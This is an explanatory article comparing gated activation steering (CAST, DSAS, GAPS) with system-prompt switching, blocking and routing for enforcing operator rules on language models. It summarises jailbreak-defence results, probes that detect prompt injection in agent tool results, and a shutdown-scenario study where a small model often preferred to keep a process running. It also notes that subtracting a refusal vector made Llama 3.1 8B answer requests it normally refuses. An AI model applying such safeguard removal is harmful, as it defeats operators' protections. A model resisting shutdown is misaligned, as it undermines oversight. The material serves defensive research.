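# Gated activation steering compared with prompt switching, blocking and model routing

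## Detecting a category of request and acting on it

Organisations that offer a large language model to the public often want it to behave differently on one category of request. A housing charity may want its assistant to explain how tenancy deposits work but never to advise a tenant on a legal dispute. A general chatbot should help with chemistry homework but not with chemical weapons. Retraining the model for every such rule is slow and can disturb its behaviour on unrelated requests, so operators usually leave the trained model unchanged and add a detector, which recognises the category, and an action, which changes what happens next. The action can alter the model's internal calculations while it runs, which researchers call activation steering, or it can change the model's instructions, block the request, or pass it to another model.

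### How a model processes a request

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update to every list and adds it. These lists are the model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token in each layer, so a prompt of a hundred tokens produces about thirteen million numbers. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats.

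A language model first reads the whole prompt, a phase called prefill, and then generates the reply token by token. A detector can run at the end of prefill, before the user sees any of the reply, as in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026). It can also keep running during generation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses continuous checking because it found that some disguised requests become recognisable only once the model has begun to answer.

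The prompt usually opens with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the operator writes and the user does not normally see. Since thousands of conversations share these instructions, a server can store the computation for them in a prefix cache and skip that part of prefill the next time. The cache helps only while the opening text and the model stay the same. If one sentence in the system prompt changes, the server must recompute everything from that point on, and a different model cannot use the stored numbers at all.

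Activation steering edits a model's activations as they pass through its layers. The simplest version computes h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation at some layer, v is a steering vector of the same length and α sets the strength. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, obtained v from requests paired with good and bad replies, such as a question about hotwiring a car with one reply that declines and another that explains how. They averaged the activations for each group and subtracted the complying average from the refusing one, so v points from complying towards refusing. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, warn that a small α may have no effect and a large one can make the reply incoherent.

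### Two kinds of detector, four actions

A refusal vector applied to every request makes a model refuse harmless questions too, so in practice steering needs a detector to trigger it, a combination called gated steering. One kind of detector is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In the linear form that Cunningham and colleagues start from, its score is p = σ(w·h + b). The probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a learned weight from w, adds up the products and a constant b, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a probability between 0 and 1. The detector fires if p exceeds a threshold set by the operator. The other kind is a text classifier, a separate model that reads the request, the reply or both and assigns a category. One example is Llama Guard 2, which Meta built on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

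Either kind of detector can trigger different actions. Stickland and colleagues tried both a probe and Llama Guard 2 as triggers for steering, and they point out that a classifier could instead switch the system prompt or route to a different model. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, compared actions using the same detector, a linear probe for harmful requests on Falcon-Mamba-7B, an open model. Steering towards refusal cut the success rate of one family of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) from 98% to 5%. A fixed refusal message on the same trigger did equally well, and they conclude that the steering gate "adds no defense strength of its own". The drop is therefore due to the detector, and an operator who only wants a refusal would need another reason to use steering.

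Real systems use most of the combinations. Lee and colleagues' method, Conditional Activation Steering, uses activations for both steps, with one stored vector to recognise the topic and another to change the reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a defence for Anthropic's Claude models in which separate models read the text and decide whether to block it. The later Constitutional Classifiers++ runs a probe first. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also starts with a probe for cybersecurity requests, but in most interfaces a flagged request goes to another Claude model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). OpenAI runs a safety router in ChatGPT that moves some sensitive conversations to a different model. vLLM Semantic Router, an open-source program that sits in front of a model server, can attach a system prompt written for the category it finds.

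| | Steer | Switch prompt | Block | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reads activations** | Conditional Activation Steering | | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Claude Fable 5 |
| **Reads text** | Llama Guard 2 as a trigger for steering | vLLM Semantic Router | Constitutional Classifiers, first version | ChatGPT's safety router |

The systems fit the rows less neatly than the table suggests. Both Anthropic systems in the upper row are cascades, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second classifier, a language model that takes more compute to run. ChatGPT's place in the lower row is based on OpenAI's general description of its router, since the company has not published a detailed design.

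A system by Dong and colleagues comes close to filling the empty cell. They attached a probe to AI agents, models that use tools such as email, to recognise tool results that contain planted instructions. When the probe fires, the system inserts a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On the open model Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the rate of successful attacks in difficult test settings from 34.6% to zero. This is not quite prompt switching, because the warning comes after the conversation and leaves the system prompt unchanged. That placement also has the practical advantage of keeping the prefix cache intact.

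A customer who rents a model over the internet usually cannot read or edit its activations, which rules out steering and most probes. Dong and colleagues found a partial workaround for detection. They fed other models' transcripts to the small open model Qwen3-8B, and a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations did about as well as probes on the models that had produced the transcripts.

### One legal question under each action

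Suppose a tenant writes to the housing charity's assistant that her landlord is keeping her deposit, and asks whether she should sue and what to put in the claim. The charity forbids legal advice, and the detector fires. (Lee and colleagues use the mirror image of this rule as an example, an assistant that refuses everything except legal questions.)

If the action is steering, the server adds a refusal vector at several layers while the model writes. The tenant reads an apology written by the model, whose wording may vary between attempts, and she sees nothing on the screen to show that the operator has intervened. She may not get the address of an advice centre either, because the vector pushes the model towards refusal without specifying what to offer instead.

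With prompt switching, the server can give the model such instructions by adding a few sentences to the system prompt. For example, it can tell the model to explain the general rules on deposits and name a free advice service, but not to discuss the tenant's own case. The tenant still sees no sign of the switch unless the charity chooses to show one.

A block ends the exchange, and the tenant sees a fixed message saying that the assistant cannot help with legal disputes. A developer who builds on somebody else's model may have to write that message. When Fable 5's safeguards block a request from a developer's program, Anthropic returns a technically normal response with the stop reason "refusal", and the program has to turn that into a readable message.

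With routing, a second model answers, perhaps one that the charity has set up for general legal information. The operator decides what to tell the tenant about the switch. In the Claude apps, when a request is routed from Fable 5 to another model, the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered, as described in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead. Another operator could switch models without telling the user. Routing changes only which model answers, so it enforces the charity's rule only if the second model follows it.

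### False triggers and misses

A false trigger occurs when the detector fires on an input outside the category, as when the tenant asks for help with a courtroom scene in her novel and gets the treatment meant for legal disputes. A miss occurs when the detector doesn't fire on an input inside the category, as when she asks how to word a firm letter so that the landlord finally pays, but uses no legal vocabulary. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false triggers. False triggers can be common on inputs that resemble the category. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

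The harm from a false trigger depends on the action. If the request is blocked, the novelist gets no answer. Routing gives her an answer, though possibly a weaker one. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to another model. Switching the prompt might only add an unwanted paragraph about consulting a lawyer.

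Steering is harder to predict. Stickland and colleagues found that vectors strong enough to improve safety also lowered the quality of ordinary replies. They therefore trained the model beforehand so that steering would change its output on ordinary requests very little. The combined system reduced successful jailbreaks of Llama-2-chat-7B, a model from 2023, by 44% and lost 1.5% on a test of conversational quality. The training reduced the harm that false triggers do to ordinary replies but did not make them rarer.

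Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, used a detector for scenarios about shutting down an AI system or another process. It caught 75% of them, and 90% of its alarms were correct. None of its eight false triggers changed the model's final choice, because the procedure tries several small steering adjustments and keeps the original answer unless one of them passes a set of checks. This is only limited reassurance, because the procedure rarely changes the model's choice at all. It did so in only two of the 96 held-out shutdown scenarios.

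After a miss, no action runs and the user gets the model's usual response. The tenant may get poor advice about her letter, but a miss on a weapons question could be far worse. The choice of action still affects how many misses an operator has to accept. An operator whose action is mild can set a low threshold and tolerate the extra false alarms, while one who blocks outright has to accept more misses. Cascades take advantage of this by using a screen that takes little compute to decide which requests get a closer check. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the screen flagged about a tenth of all traffic, a rate that would be unworkable if each flag meant a refusal.

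### Five points of comparison

A probe adds very little latency because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas a text classifier has to process the conversation separately. The action can add more delay than the detector, because changing the system prompt or switching models may require a fresh prefill. Steering avoids this, but on the pass in which the detector fires, the vector can only affect layers after the probe. Stickland and colleagues had to place their probe at layer 20 of 32 because probes on earlier layers classified badly.

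Detecting a category of request takes computation and memory. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that linear probes matched the performance of a separate classifier 2% of the size of the main model, with almost no extra computation. The text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Llama Guard 2 roughly doubled the number of parameters that Stickland and colleagues had to hold in memory, though the proportional increase would be smaller with a much larger main model.

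Upkeep is the work of keeping the system correct as models and rules change. An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Probes and steering vectors are tied to a particular model's activations, though probes can transfer to related models. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes from a base model kept similar accuracy on two successors in each of four model families, but their thresholds did not carry over from one dataset to another. Bosco and Srinivasan likewise found that copying one model's settings to another failed. A new model therefore requires new measurements, even if the old probe still works.

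Transparency means different things to users and auditors. Users may want to know that something intervened, and they depend mostly on the operator to tell them. An auditor wants to know what the rule is. With a system prompt, the auditor can read the rule in a sentence, but a steering vector is a few thousand numbers, and the auditor can learn its effect only by testing.

The fifth point is the claim that activations reveal what the wording of a request hides. An attacker can use riddles or code words to make a request look harmless, but the model still has to work out what it means in order to answer, and its activations may reflect that meaning. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues on these grounds that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's output, and reports that the company's probe and text classifier each catch things the other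 misses. However, the model computes its activations from the same text, so a good enough text classifier could reach the same verdict, and a probe may have learned little more than a list of alarming words. The argument also applies only to detection, and gives no reason to expect a steering vector to work better than a well-written prompt once the detector has fired.

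## Conditional Activation Steering: a gate and an added vector inside one model

Conditional Activation Steering (CAST) puts the detector and the action inside the same model. Lee and colleagues, most of them at IBM Research, released the method in 2024 and presented it in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The operator stores a condition vector for the detector and a steering vector for the action, and leaves the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged.

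### Two vectors from contrasting texts

The same procedure produces both vectors. The operator collects two sets of texts that differ in one respect, runs them through the model and records the activations at every layer. For the refusal vector, Lee and colleagues took 100 instructions from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday requests to a chatbot. To each instruction they added the opening of a refusal, such as "Sorry I can't", or of a willing answer, such as "Sure! Let me". Combining the instructions with 100 such openings gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the activations over only the opening's tokens. Since both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, their activations differ mostly because one refuses and the other complies.

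For a condition vector, the contrast is between the prompts themselves. To detect harmful requests, Lee and colleagues used a language model to write 4,050 examples, 90 for each of 45 kinds of harm, and paired each with a random Alpaca instruction. This time they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt.

Each text is now a point in a space with one dimension for each of the layer's numbers. The procedure subtracts the points' mean and applies principal component analysis, which finds the line along which the points are most spread out. The direction of this line becomes the condition vector. If harmful and harmless prompts form two separate clouds, the line runs from one to the other. If the texts differ more in something else, the line may follow that difference instead. Lee and colleagues mention length as one possible source of such a bias when the prompts are long.

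### How the gate works

CAST changes an activation according to this formula:

h′ = h + f(sim(h, proj_c h)) · α · v

Here h is the activation, c the condition vector, v the steering vector and α the strength. The projection proj_c h is the part of h that lies along c, and equals ((h·c)/(c·c))c. Sim is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The function f equals 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold θ and 0 otherwise, so the steering vector is either added in full or not added at all.

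As a two-dimensional example, let the condition vector be (1,0), the steering vector (0,1), the strength 2 and the threshold 0.5. The activation (3,4) has the projection (3,0) onto the condition vector. The cosine similarity between the activation and its projection is (3×3 + 4×0)/(5×3) = 0.6, which is above the threshold, so CAST adds 2×(0,1) to get (3,6). The activation (1,4) has the projection (1,0) and a similarity of 1/√17, or about 0.24, which is below the threshold, so CAST doesn't change it.

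An activation of (−3,4) would also score 0.6, because its projection is (−3,0). The similarity therefore measures how much of the activation lies along the condition line, in either direction. The formula doesn't subtract the mean from the activation, so ordinary prompts also have some component along this line. A category can therefore have a lower similarity than usual, and the operator has to learn from examples whether the gate should fire above or below the threshold.

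*CAST*, by Lee, Padhi and colleagues, demonstrates the method by making the open model Hermes 2 Pro refuse legal questions. At layer 7, four non-legal requests, such as one for a short story about a cat, had similarities between 0.039 and 0.042, while four legal ones had similarities between 0.030 and 0.035. The gate fired below a threshold of 0.038, so it classified all eight prompts correctly, but the decision depends on differences of a few thousandths.

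The similarities in the demonstration are so small partly because two unrelated directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. The software also differs slightly from the plain formula because it applies the tanh function to the projection, which maps every number to between −1 and 1. Lee and colleagues found the gate more predictable with this step. It would not change the similarity in the two-dimensional example, because it shortens (3,0) without changing its direction.

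A search program tries many combinations of layer, threshold and side on the training prompts and keeps the one with the highest F1 score, which is high only if the gate both catches most of the category and raises few false alarms. The best F1 for the legal gate in the demonstration was 0.829. If misses and false alarms were balanced, the gate would miss about one legal prompt in six, and about one in six of its alarms would be false. The prompts also use a lot of legal vocabulary (one mentions "jurisprudential methodology" at the start), so they are easier to recognize as legal than the tenant's request for a firm letter to her landlord.

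The gate checks the prompt once, on the model's first pass through it. If the gate fires, the steering vector acts on every later pass, influencing every token of the reply. The check usually happens in an early layer and the steering in later ones, so both can happen on the same pass. In Hermes 2 Pro, the check for harmful prompts is in layer 7, and the steering toward refusal is in layer 15 and layers 17 to 24. Because the gate checks only the prompt, CAST, as tested, cannot react to a request whose purpose becomes clear only in the reply. Constitutional Classifiers++ keeps checking during generation to catch such requests.

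### Refusing harmful requests

In their main experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether CAST could make seven open models refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They used 450 harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. They compared each model without steering, with the refusal vector added on every prompt, and with the vector added only when the gate triggered it. Each cell of the table gives the percentage of harmful prompts refused, then the percentage of harmless ones.

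| Model | Unsteered | Vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 4B | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| OLMo 7B | 53.1 / 5.2 | 93.3 / 89.6 | 86.2 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr 7B | 35.8 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 94.8 | 88.2 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8 / 2.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 83.3 / 3.0 |
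| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

The refusal vector makes most of these models useless without a gate, but with one, refusals of harmless requests rise by at most 6.6 percentage points over the unsteered model. Hermes 2 Pro refuses 98% of harmful prompts with the vector alone and 83% with the gate, because the gate misses some of them. NeuralDaredevil's developer had deliberately removed its tendency to refuse, and CAST restored much of it without retraining. Qwen 1.5 32B already refused most harmful prompts, and its refusal rate rose by only six points.

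Lee and colleagues also tested two models that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones, and Llama 2 13B refused 88.4% and 3.0%. CAST brings several weaker models into this range, which is a reasonably good result for a method that needs no training. The comparison is rough, though, because Meta may have defined harm differently.

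The test was probably easy for the detector. A language model wrote the harmful training prompts as variations on Sorry-Bench prompts, and the harmful test prompts also come from Sorry-Bench. The harmless prompts are requests such as naming two countries that use the euro, which are easy to tell apart from harmful ones. CAST's 2% or 3% is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle harmless prompts that sound harmful, on which other researchers' probes raised many false alarms. The test prompts are also undisguised, so the experiment cannot support the claim that activations reveal harmful intent hidden by a prompt's wording.

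The refusal count is also generous. It includes any reply that a small classifier labelled a refusal or that contained a listed word or phrase, such as "sorry", "harmful" or "illegal". A full answer with a warning that something is illegal would therefore count. This affects all three columns, so the large differences between them still hold, but the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

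A refusal can also be a poor reply. In the demonstration by Lee and colleagues, the steered model answers one legal question by saying that it is "not an AI" and, in the next sentence, that as a chatbot it cannot give legal advice. Under the gate, the replies to the four non-legal requests matched the unsteered model's word for word. When the same vector acted on every prompt, the model answered a request for a dialogue about cats with a string of apologies that had a "Goodbye" in the middle.

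### Combining rules, and one comparison with a prompt

The rule so far has been to refuse if the prompt is harmful. Lee and colleagues then built separate condition vectors for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health advice and crime planning. They had GPT-4o rewrite everyday instructions for each topic, so that a request for three adjectives describing a day became a request for three aspects of copyright law. The rewrites kept the first word and approximate length, so the gate could not rely on the form of the request. However, a text classifier could presumably also detect the topic from words such as "copyright law".

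An operator can combine such gates. The rule "if hate speech or legal opinion, then refuse" applies when either similarity crosses its own threshold, and the operator can run each check at the layer that suits it best. Reversing the comparison makes a health assistant refuse everything except health questions. The reversed rule also worked on topics not used to build the vectors, including gambling and malware, because it refuses any prompt that does not resemble the permitted topic.

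How well these reversed rules work depends on the topic. In tests, restricting a model to hate speech worked better than restricting it to legal opinions. Lee and colleagues attribute this to distance in meaning, because the gate separated a topic more cleanly the further it lay from the others. Law overlaps with crime, health and money, so a housing charity would face one of the harder boundaries. Rules can also interfere with each other. When Lee and colleagues used one rule to suppress refusals and another to induce them, the induced refusals often became weaker.

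They compared CAST with a prompt only in this topic-restriction experiment. The prompt instructed the model to answer questions on the permitted topic and refuse all others, and CAST did better for most of the topics. This is weak evidence against prompting, because the model had to both recognise the topic and refuse based on the prompt alone, so its failures may be failures to recognise the topic. A fairer comparison would be between gated steering and a prompt that the server adds only after the same gate has fired, which the next section discusses. No experiment used a text classifier as the gate. The paper therefore shows that a gate improves steering, but not that this gate is better than another detector, or that steering is better than another action.

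### A gate that sets the strength

CAST's gate makes one yes-or-no decision for the whole reply. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace it with a probe that sets the strength separately for every token at every steered layer. Apple researchers did much of the work, and the first version of the paper appeared in December 2025. The method, DSAS for short, computes

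h′ = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

where T(h) is the activation after steering by any existing method and g is the probe's output, a number between 0 and 1. If T simply adds αv, this reduces to h + gαv. In the earlier example, where αv is (0,2), a probe output of 0.9 would move (3,4) to (3,5.8), and an output of 0.1 would move (1,4) to (1,4.2). A doubtful token gets a weak push, where CAST would have to choose between a full push and none.

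The probe needs little training data. In the main experiment, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues trained it on 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. They used each sentence's average activation because the individual tokens had no labels. The probe classified 600 new comments with 76% to 80% accuracy, depending on the model.

They then measured how far each method could cut toxic output from three models without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering the MMLU score by more than 3%. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The table gives the lowest toxicity, in per cent, that each method reached within those limits. LinEAS is a more elaborate form of steering that learns a scaling and a shift for every number in the activation.

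| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Added vector, no gate | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Added vector with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 4.0 | 2.3 | 12.8 |

The third and fourth rows give the cleanest comparison, because the steering is the same and only the gate differs. DSAS improves the result on all three models, but it does not always beat CAST. On the largest model, CAST beat every version of DSAS tested, including LinEAS with DSAS, except the one that used a simple added vector. On Gemma 2, CAST did worse than an added vector with no gate, because CAST's gate seldom fired and the vector was rarely applied.

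CAST's gate was poor at recognising toxicity. Its F1 score was 70% to 73% with its best settings, while a detector that fires on everything would score 67% on a set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless texts. The gate did much worse here than its results on harmful requests would suggest, which fits the suspicion that those requests were easy to tell from harmless ones.

When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added heavy noise to the training data for DSAS's probe, the probe's output settled around 0.5 for every token. They regard this failure as safe because DSAS then behaves like ordinary steering at half strength. But it also steers the requests an operator wanted to leave untouched. CAST's gate, by contrast, may activate on every request or on none if it breaks.

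In an example from the same paper, the researchers steered a model away from bananas, using refusals as the behaviour to move towards. Given a sentence about a monkey that eats bananas, one steered version continued with cheese and another drifted into text about files and integers. A story about an old man in a forest, which has nothing to do with bananas, still read normally. The gate selected the right passages, but the vector gave little control over what the model wrote instead, and better gating doesn't remove that limit.

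### Gating single numbers

When the gate in CAST or DSAS opens, the steering vector changes thousands of numbers at once. Many of them may have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two further checks, each of which applies to the individual numbers in an activation, which they call neurons. With these checks the formula becomes

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v

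where g is the gate from CAST or DSAS, ⊙ means multiplication number by number, and the two masks m consist of ones and zeros.

The mask m_sep is fixed in advance and keeps a neuron only if its values differ reliably between toxic and harmless examples. The test uses the probability that a random toxic example has a higher value than a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for a neuron that carries no information. With 700 examples of each kind, the mask keeps neurons for which this probability is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61.

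The mask m_post changes with every token. It compares the neuron's current value with two bell curves, one for its values on toxic text and one for its values on harmless text, and allows steering only if the toxic curve fits better. Suppose a neuron averages 2 on toxic text and 5 on harmless text, with equal spread. A value of 3 is closer to the toxic average, so it is steered. A value of 4 is closer to the harmless average, so the mask leaves it unchanged. Steering it would distort the activation without making the text less toxic.

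Fereidouni and colleagues tested the masks on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B, with limits on damage similar to those in the DSAS experiments. On Gemma, 6.52% of the unsteered continuations were toxic. CAST alone reduced this to 3.70%, and CAST with the masks reduced it to 2.14%. DSAS alone reduced it to 3.52%, and DSAS with the masks reduced it to 0.48%. On Qwen, the masks lowered toxicity from 3.56% to 2.12% with CAST and from 4.06% to 2.32% with DSAS. Most of the gain came from m_post. On Qwen with DSAS, using only that mask lowered toxicity to 1.86%, compared with 2.32% for both masks.

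In the same experiments, Fereidouni and colleagues compared DSAS with CAST, using the same kind of steering vector at the same layer for both gates. The two performed almost equally on Gemma, and CAST did slightly better on Qwen. So the advantage of DSAS in its own paper probably came partly from the steering methods it was paired with and the number of layers they acted on, as well as from its graded strength.

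The masks helped less with a different task, stopping the models from mentioning concepts such as football, clouds or babies. CAST with the masks still left 49% of the original mentions on Gemma and 61% on Qwen. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers report each method at the steering strength that did best in the evaluation, whereas an operator has to fix the strength before users arrive.

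### A separate classifier as the trigger

In CAST, the detector and the steering vector have the same form and come from the same procedure, but the formula doesn't require this. The function f could be any detector that outputs 0 or 1. A September 2026 study of shutdown scenarios separates the detector from the steering vector.

Davaripour asked a very small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to choose between accepting the shutdown of a process and keeping it running. The detector was a classifier built from many small decision trees, with 50 inputs drawn from layers 6, 10 and 18. The steering vector was added only at layer 10. To find it, Davaripour calculated how a small change in each number of the activation would alter the model's preference for keeping the process running, averaged the results over 24 training scenarios, and reversed the direction.

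If the detector fires and the model's choice is to keep the process running, the program tries up to five steering strengths, from weakest to strongest. It uses the first that changes the choice to shutdown without moving too much probability away from the two valid answers. A single answer can therefore need several extra passes through part of the model.

The detector and the action are worth measuring separately, because here the detector did respectably but the steering hardly ever changed the model's choice. A better detector would therefore hardly have helped. Davaripour presented each scenario twice, once with the options in each order. Among the detected cases, there were 84 presentations in which the model preferred to keep the process running, and steering changed its choice in only two. In both, the model had already accepted shutdown when the options came in the other order, so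 the vector may only have changed choices that were already close.

This detector still reads the model's own activations, so the study shows only that the gate doesn't have to be a condition vector or share a layer with the steering. Stickland and colleagues provide evidence that steering doesn't need an internal detector, since they triggered it with Llama Guard 2.

### What gated steering offers and what it needs

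Lee and colleagues recommend their method because it doesn't change the model's weights, can combine rules and adds little computation. These claims are correct, but none is a strong reason to choose steering over the alternatives.

Because the method leaves the model's weights unchanged, the operator can remove a rule instantly, and a request that does not trigger the gate gets the model's normal answer. Retraining guarantees neither, but prompt switching, blocking and routing provide both because they also act only after a detector fires. The method still has to be tuned for each new model. The best threshold for harmful requests was 0.031 on one model and 0.558 on another, and the steering strength ranged from 1.1 to 26. The program finds the threshold, but Lee and colleagues searched for the strength and the steering layers by hand. They estimate that most of their experiments take less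 than an hour to repeat.

The ability to combine rules comes from the detector, so an operator can write "if this or that" with any set of classifiers, whatever action follows. Combining rules this way also adds to the false positives. If five gates each fired independently on 2% of harmless requests, nearly 10% of harmless requests would trigger at least one gate.

The check takes a few simple operations on one layer's activations, once per prompt, and the steering is an addition for each token. In theory, this is negligible next to the billions of calculations the model performs for every token. Lee and colleagues measured how long it takes to extract the vectors, but not how long it takes to serve replies. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found that their more elaborate gate slows generation by a few per cent.

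Conditional activation steering requires access to the model's activations, which most operators don't have. For the demonstration, the researchers downloaded the weights of Hermes 2 Pro and ran the model on their own hardware, because the software has to read one layer and write to others while the model runs. A company that hosts an open model can do this, and so can a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI with its own models. The housing charity could do it only if it ran its own model or if its supplier offered gated steering as a service. People with this access can also use it to bypass safeguards. Lee and colleagues made Llama 3.1 8B answer categories of request that it would normally refuse by subtracting the refusal vector where they had previously added it.

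## Switching the system prompt when a category is detected

An operator who cannot access a model's activations can still switch its system prompt when a detector fires. vLLM Semantic Router, developed by people at IBM Research, Red Hat, Tencent and elsewhere, is a convenient example because both its design and its code are public.

### From request to prompt

A web proxy intercepts each request to the model and passes it to the router, which classifies the text, chooses a rule, edits the request and forwards it. The model can run on the operator's own hardware or belong to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

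*When to Reason* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes the original classifier, which is based on ModernBERT, a small language model that outputs labels instead of a reply. It was trained on about 12,000 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14 subjects, including law, health and economics. *vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version in which several classifiers share one base model and each adds a small set of its own weights. The subject classifier outputs a label and a confidence between 0 and 1.

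The operator decides what each label triggers. vLLM Semantic Router's *Category Configuration* documents a table in which every category has a name, a system prompt, a setting for step-by-step reasoning and a score for each available model. In the newer version, the operator writes rules that use AND, OR and NOT to combine subjects with twelve other kinds of signal, such as keywords, language and request length. If several rules match, the router normally applies the one with the highest priority.

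The housing charity would need such a combination. A rule for the subject "law" would probably fire on questions about how deposits work as well as on a tenant's question about suing her landlord, and the charity forbids only the second. The charity could add a signal based on example sentences, such as "Should I take my landlord to court?" The router converts the request and each example into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and computes the cosine similarity between the request and each example. The signal fires if the highest similarity reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 and similarities of 0.62, 0.85 and 0.40, it would fire because of the second example.

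Once a rule matches, the router can apply the rule's prompt in two ways. "Replace" substitutes it for the whole system prompt, so the charity would have to repeat anything it still wanted from the original, such as the assistant's name and tone. "Insert" places it in front of the existing system prompt, so the operator has to make sure the two agree. Both modes change the start of the conversation, so the router loses the benefit of the prefix cache.

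The same rule could instead block the request by returning a fixed message, or restrict it to certain models.

### Published accuracy and delay

According to Liu and colleagues, keyword checks take less than a millisecond and signals that need a neural network take 10 to 120 milliseconds. The router runs them at the same time, so together they take about as long as the slowest one. Choosing the rule takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

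Wang and colleagues tested the router on MMLU-Pro with the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B. It raised accuracy from 48.3% to 58.6% and cut the average response time from 24.8 to 13.1 seconds. However, the router in this test turned step-by-step reasoning on or off instead of switching system prompts, which explains why replies became faster even though the router added a step.

Wang and colleagues also report no accuracy for the classifier itself. They trained it on questions from the benchmark they used for the test and do not mention holding any out, so the training data may have included the test questions with their subject labels. A tenant's message is very different from an exam question, so the charity would have to measure misses and false triggers on its own traffic.

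### Prompts and vectors on AxBench

Prompt switching is easy to build, but it may not change a reply better than a steering vector would. Comparisons of the two usually start with AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. It contains thousands of concepts, each described in a phrase. The model has to follow an ordinary instruction while working a concept into the reply. For example, a user might ask how to boil an egg while the operator wants references to sailing. The operator can request the concept in the prompt or steer the activations towards it.

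Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, use the same test and explain its scoring. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, gives each reply 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The total is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Scores of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2. If any of the three is zero, the overall score is zero, as with a reply that is full of sailing but never mentions the egg.

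On Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, prompting scored 0.731. A plain steering vector, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, scored 0.178. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, prompting scored 1.075 and the plain vector 0.322. Vectors from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into more interpretable features, scored lower still. Strengthening a vector brought more of the concept into the reply but steadily made the reply less fluent and less responsive to the instruction.

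The AxBench comparison is useful here because it contains no detector. Every test item calls for a concept, and both the prompt and the vector are always on, as they would be after a perfect detector had triggered them. The plain vector is also similar to the vectors that Stickland and colleagues and Lee and colleagues used for refusal. But refusing is simpler than working a topic into an answer, so a vector that fails on AxBench may still make a model refuse.

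### A learned intervention that beats the prompt

Jin and colleagues suspected that steering did badly because a fixed vector pushes every token in the same direction. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network to calculate the push. The network takes the current activation, the concept's description and a time value t, and outputs a direction v. FLAS applies it in N small steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) · v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

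Here c is the concept and T sets the overall strength. The main experiments use N = 3 steps and T = 2, so each step adds two thirds of the network's output. If the network always returned the same vector, the three steps would add up to twice that vector, which is ordinary steering with a strength of 2. The network recalculates the direction after every step and for every token, so the path can bend.

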